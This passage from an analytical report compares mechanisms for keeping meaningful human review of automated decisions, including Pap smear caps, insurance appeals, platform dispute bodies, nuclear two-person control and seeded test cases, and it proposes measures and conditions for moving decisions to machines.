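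The proficiency test has less support. A doctor quoted in the magazine CAP Today said the problem in 1987 was mostly bad management, not unqualified technicians. The test allows two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each, which is two and a half times as long as a technician has when working at the workload cap. In 1995, under a court order, the US health department proposed testing people at the cap's pace (HHS's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing*). Moriarty thought people had mainly become better at taking the test. Another pathologist, Michael Henry, acknowledged that the test may have removed a few poor screeners at first.

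### How software changed the count

In 2003, the FDA approved a device that scans each slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. The technician looks at these areas and examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong. The FDA set a daily limit of 200 slides for this device and 170 for a competing one that followed about five years later.

Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that a technician had examined both ways. In July 2010, the FDA published a clarification:

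| How the technician examined the slide | Count toward the limit of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the areas the software selected | 0.5 |
| The whole slide, without the software | 1 |
| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 |

If one slide in five needs a full examination, each slide counts as 0.7 on average, and the technician can handle about 142 slides a day. If two in five need one, the average rises to 0.9 and the maximum falls to 111. This method gives technicians more time per slide when the cases are harder. But a laboratory that rewards output would give them a reason to order fewer full examinations.

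When no slide needs a full examination, the rule allows 200 a day, or 2.4 minutes each. That is about the pace that caused the scandal in 1987. This pace may be safe if the software reliably selects the right areas, because the technician has much less to examine. But a technician who looks only at those areas cannot catch an abnormality that the software left out.

Henry said in 2010 that nobody yet knew how the new counts affected accuracy. In 2012, the American Society for Cytotechnology, which represents the technicians, called the limit too high for software-assisted screening. Its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* suggested a count of 70 and no more than seven hours of screening a day. The society's members would benefit from lighter workloads, but its concern is consistent with the studies of volume and accuracy.

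Moriarty had also heard rumors of laboratory owners who might treat 200 slides as a quota, although federal guidance forbids using the maximum as a performance target. The Pap smear rules kept people making the decisions and guaranteed them a minimum amount of time, but that minimum fell when laboratories began using software. The rules probably also helped people catch errors, though the evidence comes mostly from workload studies and expert judgment.

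### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

An appeal brings a person back into a decision only when someone files one. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. The plans at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

Some reversals happen because the doctor supplies a document that was missing from the original request, so not every reversal shows that the first reviewer misjudged the file. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, but even a modest error rate among the unappealed denials would leave many patients without care they should have received. The table treats every reversal as the correction of a wrong denial and every upheld denial as correct.

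| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials left in place | Share of all wrong denials corrected on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 360,000 | 51 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.1 million | 26 percent |
| 81 percent, as among appealed denials | 2.9 million | 12 percent |

A high reversal rate means that appeals work well for the people who file them. It doesn't mean that appeals catch most wrong denials, because most denials are never appealed. To find out which row is closest to the truth, an insurer or regulator would have to recheck a random sample of unappealed denials.

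Plans also seem to have learned little from their reversals. The reversal rate stayed above 80 percent every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent. If plans had used successful appeals to fix their initial reviews, the reversal rate would probably have fallen.

The pattern is stronger for nursing care after a hospital stay. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general examined June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The 19 insurers reviewed denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. So for every 1,000 denials, insurers reversed about 171, and about 820 were never appealed.

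UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which supplied the nH Predict software, handled half of these requests. It denied 14 percent, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that patients appealed. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. It recommended that CMS fix the initial reviews, but CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

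Who hears the appeal also matters. A Medicare Advantage plan reconsiders its own denial first, but if it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The rate was lower in two programs without automatic outside review, at 47 percent in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

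HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage plans look more closely at appeals. That is plausible, but the three programs cover different patients and services, and their initial denials may differ in quality. Reversal rates also vary within Medicare, ranging from 14 to 86 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to a second inspector general's report cited by ASHE, the hospital engineers' association.

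### Independent rulings on platform decisions

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body, usually at no charge. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted 12,400 as eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

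| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Ruled for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

Where the center's staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Including default rulings raises the figure to 88 percent, but those rulings mostly reflect whether platforms cooperate. Platforms cooperate least on account suspensions. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of the cases the center decided. The center disagreed with about a third of the suspensions in that smaller group.

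Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases, though it too had to decide many cases without seeing the content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares User Rights' recommendations with what platforms then did. The final outcome matched the recommendation in almost 90 percent of TikTok cases but only about 13 percent of cases involving Meta's platforms. Two of the paper's authors work for User Rights and so have an interest in the system's success, but the gap between platforms is too large to dismiss.

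An appeals body's ruling corrects nothing if the platform ignores it. Three advocacy organizations brought Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes about potentially harmful posts that platforms had left up. The center disagreed with the platforms in 68 percent of the cases it could review, but the vast majority of those posts are still online, according to its chief executive (Hughes, 2026, in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*).

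These bodies also review very few cases. Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That leaves about 115 million decisions in place. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52 percent of the closed cases.

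*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats the 52 percent as evidence of mistakes that platforms had upheld after users complained. That is probably true of some, but users can go to an independent body without first complaining to the platform. The rulings are most useful for showing a platform which of its rules it applies badly. For instance, in the cases it reviewed where a platform had left up posts reported as hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform 70 percent of the time.

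### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

Medical reviewers and moderators usually work through their cases alone, but US rules require at least two authorized people to be present with a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. In a launch center for land-based missiles, two officers must confirm that an order is authentic and turn their switches together. A launch normally also requires a second crew in another center.

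Two-person control has a strong record against the main danger it is meant to prevent, since there is no known case of an unauthorized US nuclear launch. But the officers check only that an order is genuine, and the president can give the order alone, so this check would not stop a launch that the president ordered because of a false alarm.

Required checks on nuclear weapons have lapsed at least once. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles under one wing of a B-52 bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the warheads were missing, and they went without the guard that nuclear weapons require. Several teams had skipped required checks, and a member of the flight crew had inspected only the unarmed missiles under the other wing.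 An Air Force general blamed "an erosion of adherence to weapons-handling standards".

In 2013, the Associated Press reported that launch officers had twice that year broken the rules by leaving a blast door open while their partner slept. In January 2014, the Air Force suspended more than 90 launch officers in a scandal over cheating on monthly proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers felt they needed perfect scores to be promoted. As with Pap smears, the test results were a poor measure of how people did their daily work.

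None of these lapses came from a growing queue. The flight from Minot was one of a series that moved retired missiles, and people had grown used to the task. A second person adds little protection if each assumes someone else has checked. Two-person control has held against unauthorized launch, at very low volume and great expense. How often it catches ordinary handling errors is not public.

### Laws, records, audits, lawsuits and contracts

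The review mechanisms used in insurance, lending, moderation and war have mostly held only in part. Laws that name who must decide have kept people's names on decisions, but California's law requiring physicians to make denials did not prevent 1.2-second reviews, if the reported figures are right. The Digital Services Act has a similar gap, and in January 2026 the European Commission was asked in the European Parliament how it enforces the ban on deciding complaints by software alone. Such laws still matter because they give courts and regulators a rule to enforce.

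Override tracking helped lenders judge their underwriters' exceptions, but it is less useful where nobody finds out later whether a decision was right. Even when tracking shows a bad trend, a manager still has to act on it.

Outside audits work best when the rule includes something an auditor can count. Bredt needed only a slide count and a timesheet to prove a violation. But an audit can miss the decisions that matter most. Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that a November audit found minor issues in how UnitedHealth's insurance arm develops its coverage policies. The audit did not examine how the insurer applies those policies, which is where a wrong denial would occur.

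Lawsuits have been effective at exposing nominal review, as they were with robo-signing, but they have corrected it slowly. The case against Cigna has not reached trial after more than three years. In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses' discretion in setting benefits for disability care at home, and recipients had to sue to learn how it had set theirs, according to Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026).

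A vendor's contractual limit lasts only as long as the customer accepts it, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. Written promises to the people affected can be stronger, and the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth rest partly on them.

### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | Did people keep deciding? | Did they catch errors? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smear cap with rescreening | Yes | Probably more than before | Software doubled the maximum |
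| Medicare Advantage appeals | Only when someone appealed | Often, in appealed cases | Nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged |
| Out-of-court platform rulings | When the platform supplied the content | Often, in reviewed cases | Platforms can ignore the ruling |
| Two-person nuclear control | Yes, at low volume | No public catch rate | Routine tasks, as at Minot |
| Law naming who decides | Formally | Unknown | A signature can satisfy it |
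| Override tracking | Yes, at some lenders | Partly measurable | Refused applicants leave no loan to check |
| Outside audit | Depends on what managers do with the findings | Where the auditor can count or recheck | Auditors may examine the wrong thing |
| Litigation | After a long delay | In the cases that reach court | Slow and expensive |
| Vendor's contractual limit | Only while the customer agrees | No data | The customer can leave |

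The Pap smear rules come closest to passing the full test. Two-person control has the best record against the main danger it is meant to prevent, but it has never been tested under a rising caseload. Appeals are useful alongside review that happens before a decision takes effect, but they are a poor substitute for it.

Signatures (the bulk signing at GMAC), training (the AI course for physicians in Pakistan) and warnings (the statement of full responsibility in the Chinese experiment) have all proved too weak on their own. Each relies on reviewers being careful but doesn't change their workload, information or incentives.

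The more successful mechanisms change those conditions. Because the Pap smear cap prevents a laboratory from speeding up its reviews, a laboratory with more slides has to hire more people, send the work elsewhere or let patients wait. In the strongest mechanisms, a second person also reviews the case and has the authority to change the result. Rescreening has an advantage over appeals because the laboratory selects the cases instead of waiting for a patient to suspect a mistake. When an inspector finds a violation, the laboratory has to redo the work, which makes rushing less profitable.

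The evidence for this comparison is thin. The Pap smear rules were introduced together, so nobody can say how much the cap, the rescreening or the threat of inspection contributed to any improvement. Dispute bodies count their own successes, and platforms pay for the bodies' procedures. The military discloses few details of nuclear handling, and the lapses that became public may not be typical. Sweden's randomized breast screening trial compared two review arrangements to test whether a program could safely do without most second readings. It did not test whether reviewers stay careful as their caseload grows.

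An organization that borrows from the Pap smear rules should therefore adopt the whole combination and set its own maximum by measuring how many errors its reviewers miss at different speeds.

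## How can an organization tell that a line has moved, and when should it move one?

Most organizations already record how many cases people review, how long each review takes and how often reviewers disagree with the machine. These figures can show that people no longer make a decision reserved for them, but an organization needs a separate test to find out whether reviewers catch errors.

### Six measures of review

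| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Referral share | People see fewer of the cases | A better machine may need fewer referrals |
| Time per case | Reviews are too short to read the file | A slow reviewer can still accept a wrong answer |
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never disagree | It depends on the machine's accuracy as well as the reviewer's |
| Catch rate | Reviewers miss many errors | It covers only the kinds of error in the test |
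| Reversals on appeal | Errors are getting past review | Most people never appeal |
| Outcomes of overridden cases | Overrides help or do harm | Nobody learns how many of the refused cases would have turned out |

The share of tasks an organization should refer to people depends on more than the machine's accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for measuring how much human review an AI agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its tasks and the second needed 29.6 percent. One likely reason is that the second system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

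Time per case is most useful when an organization compares it with the time a competent reviewer needs. Averages can hide rushed decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's study of automated recruitment tools, describes a manager who reads the answers of candidates the software rates "green" but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. Suppose the manager spends five minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 180 red ones. The average is about 33 seconds, even though each red candidate got only three. An organization should therefore measure review time separately for approvals and adverse decisions.

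*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not appeal a decision because they don't know how or fear the consequences. It also recommends checking that someone other than the original decision-maker re-examines an appealed case.

The outcomes of overridden cases matter because reviewers also make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) states that good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. An organization can check overrides by giving a sample of the cases to an expert who does not know which answer came from the machine.

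### Three reviews with the same override rate

In each row of this table, reviewers see 10,000 cases and override 100 of them, or 1 percent.

| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 1.25% | 80% | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 600 |

The first review leaves 16 times as many wrong decisions as the second, and the third does more harm than having no review.

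With *p* as the machine's error rate, *q* as the catch rate and *f* as the share of correct answers that reviewers spoil, the override rate is:

pq + (1 − p)f

The override rate alone cannot determine *p*, *q* and *f*. An organization can estimate *p* by having experts recheck a random sample of the machine's answers, and *f* by checking overrides, and then calculate *q*. If the machine errs in 5 percent of cases and reviewers override it in 1 percent, always correctly, they catch 20 percent of its errors.

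*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. That inference is fair over thousands of cases but not over a few dozen. If a machine errs in 1 percent of cases, a batch of 50 has a 60 percent chance of having no errors. A target for overrides would not help, since reviewers could meet it by changing correct answers.

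Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind of case an organization would refer to a person. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the other 76.

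### Seeded test cases at airports

Airport security has long experience with seeded test cases. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which are so rare that a careless screener could go years without a known mistake. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection* (TIP):

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags.
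2. The screener presses a button if anything looks suspicious.
3. The system immediately tells the screener whether the item was fictional.
4. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.
5. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport tracks each screener's hit rate.

European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. The tests are also meant to counter people's tendency to miss rare items. An insurer that copied the method would need its own version of the fourth step to keep any planted refusal from reaching a patient.

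*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners with higher TIP scores also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, so the scores reflect real ability. But screeners found 79 percent of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than in TIP, so TIP is better for comparing screeners or tracking changes than for estimating how many real threats they would find.

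Tests that screeners find easy are less useful for telling them apart. At first, about 93 tests per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Four years later, when average scores were higher, the same reliability required 189 tests. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues could not separate these two explanations, and they recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate nears 90 percent.

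Some test images also look artificial, for example because a bomb lies at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images to 83 screeners and found this fault in about one in six images. It made little difference. They estimated that screeners would miss 12.8 percent of the items without it and 11.7 percent with it. Excluding images of nearly empty or uncluttered baggage had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. A bank or insurer that planted only obvious errors would also overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

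This form of TIP also does not measure false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 percent, so an organization that borrows the method should also plant cases in which the machine is right.

TIP data can help managers set working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which screeners' detection declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. An organization could likewise use seeded cases to find out how long and how fast its reviewers can work before they start to miss more.

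None of this works unless managers run the tests and review the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, found that nearly 14 percent of airports had submitted no TIP results in fiscal year 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible, and it had not analyzed the results nationally. After the audit, the TSA began following up on missing data. According to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2017 that TIP kept screeners alert but was little help in designing their training.

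The TSA's covert tests had a different fault. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, partly because airports struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognize. It is safer to have someone outside the reviewers' team plant the test cases.

### How many seeded cases are enough?

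Suppose reviewers used to catch 80 percent of errors and a manager wants to know if the rate has fallen to 60 percent. The manager accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. The usual formula for the number of seeded errors is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The manager plants 29 errors and investigates if reviewers miss 10 or more. That happens about 5 percent of the time if the catch rate is still 80 percent, and about 79 percent of the time if it has fallen to 60 percent.

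Reviewing 29 seeded cases at six minutes each takes just under three hours. If one in 100 cases is seeded, a reviewer who handles 60 cases a day would need about 48 working days to see all 29. A team of ten would need five days, but the result would apply to the team as a whole and could hide one careless member.

Smaller changes take more seeded errors to detect, about 109 for a fall from 80 to 70 percent. Even if nothing has changed, 12 monthly tests have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a manager should run a second batch before blaming anyone.

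### What regulators expect

Regulators have recently become more specific about what counts as human involvement. Under the ICO's draft of March 2026, a reviewer must meet the guidance's criteria for every decision about a person, and the organization should record how that reviewer was involved. The consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

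The recruitment study shows why such records matter. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported human decisions, but it saw evidence that software was often deciding alone. The ICO now expects employers either to give every candidate meaningful human involvement or to treat the decision as automated and provide the legal safeguards, such as a way to contest it. This makes employers state openly which decisions they have handed to software.

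Surveys are a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84 percent of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment study would probably have reported checking too.

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects the person assessing a case to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A clerk who sees only the score and the data behind it would not meet that standard.

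The most practical document is the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions. It suggests tracking the error detection rate as well as override frequency, planting simulated anomalies, capping each operator's workload per shift and auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10 percent. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and neither it nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum error detection rate.

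### Six conditions for a release

An organization that wants to take a decision off the reserved list should first compare the machine with the people who decide now, working at their normal pace. *READY or Not* recommends testing the machine and its reviewers together instead of the machine alone. Suppose the machine errs in 3 percent of cases, and reviewers correct 20 percent of its errors but overturn 1 percent of its correct answers. Per 10,000 cases, the machine alone makes 300 wrong decisions and the machine with reviewers makes 337. On accuracy alone, this favors letting the machine decide without review, unless the organization can improve the review at a reasonable price.

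The second condition is that the organization has separate results for subgroups and for rare, severe errors. If 100 of 5,000 test cases are in a minority language and the machine gets all 100 right, its true error rate in that language could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, so the organization may need to collect extra cases from small groups. It should also count severe errors separately, because a machine can make fewer mistakes overall but more of the kind that kill or bankrupt someone.

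A staged start limits the damage if the tests missed something. The machine can first work alongside people without affecting anyone, then decide a small random share of cases, then more. Each stage needs a pass mark that the organization sets in advance. Utah's agreement on prescription renewals has no such pass marks.

A named person also has to be responsible for the decision, and should sign the evidence and have the power to stop the system. EDPS says operators should also be able to halt a system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

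The condition for reversal should be numerical. For example, people might resume reviewing cases if a monthly recheck of 500 finds more than 15 errors. If the machine's true error rate is 2 percent, chance alone would trigger this about one month in twenty. A software update should also prompt a new test.

An organization can reverse a move only if it has kept enough people to take the work back. In the earlier example of a queue that grew to 2,400 cases a day, full review needed 40 people. If the organization kept only four, they could review a tenth of the cases, so it would have to decide in advance which cases they would take and whether the others could wait. Those four would also need regular practice without the machine.

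The MASAI breast screening trial did well on the first condition because it compared AI-supported reading with the double reading that Swedish clinics already used. It also counted the cancers that screening missed and included an interim safety analysis before the final results. A trial cannot meet the last three conditions, so each screening program has to name an owner, decide what would trigger a reversal and keep enough radiologists. Cigna's PxDx fails the first condition because nobody has published an error rate for it or a comparison with ordinary medical review.

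### Do these tests delay the benefits?

Testing takes time, and a delay can do harm when the machine is better than the people it would replace. Suppose the current process gets 5 percent of 10,000 monthly cases wrong and the machine would get 2 percent wrong. Each month of delay means 300 more wrong decisions. Delay can also cost money. The ICO's impact assessment cites a UK government estimate that algorithms for detecting welfare fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

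But a large advantage is also quick to detect. An organization needs about 460 cases decided each way, less than a tenth of a month's volume, to tell a 5 percent error rate from a 2 percent one with the same limits on false alarms and missed differences as before. If an expert needs half an hour to establish the right answer in each case, four experts could finish in about three weeks, and the existing process can continue in the meantime.

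The objection is stronger when the right answer takes years to emerge, as with loan defaults or cancers that screening missed. In those cases, an organization could start with a small share of decisions that are easy to reverse and expand that share as results arrive. It should wait longer before expanding when an error could kill someone.

The same standard should apply to keeping a human review. A review that catches few errors delays decisions and occupies staff who could do more good elsewhere. If tests with planted errors show that a review catches almost nothing, the organization should fix it or openly stop reserving the decision for humans, unless the reviewer is there to give someone a hearing.
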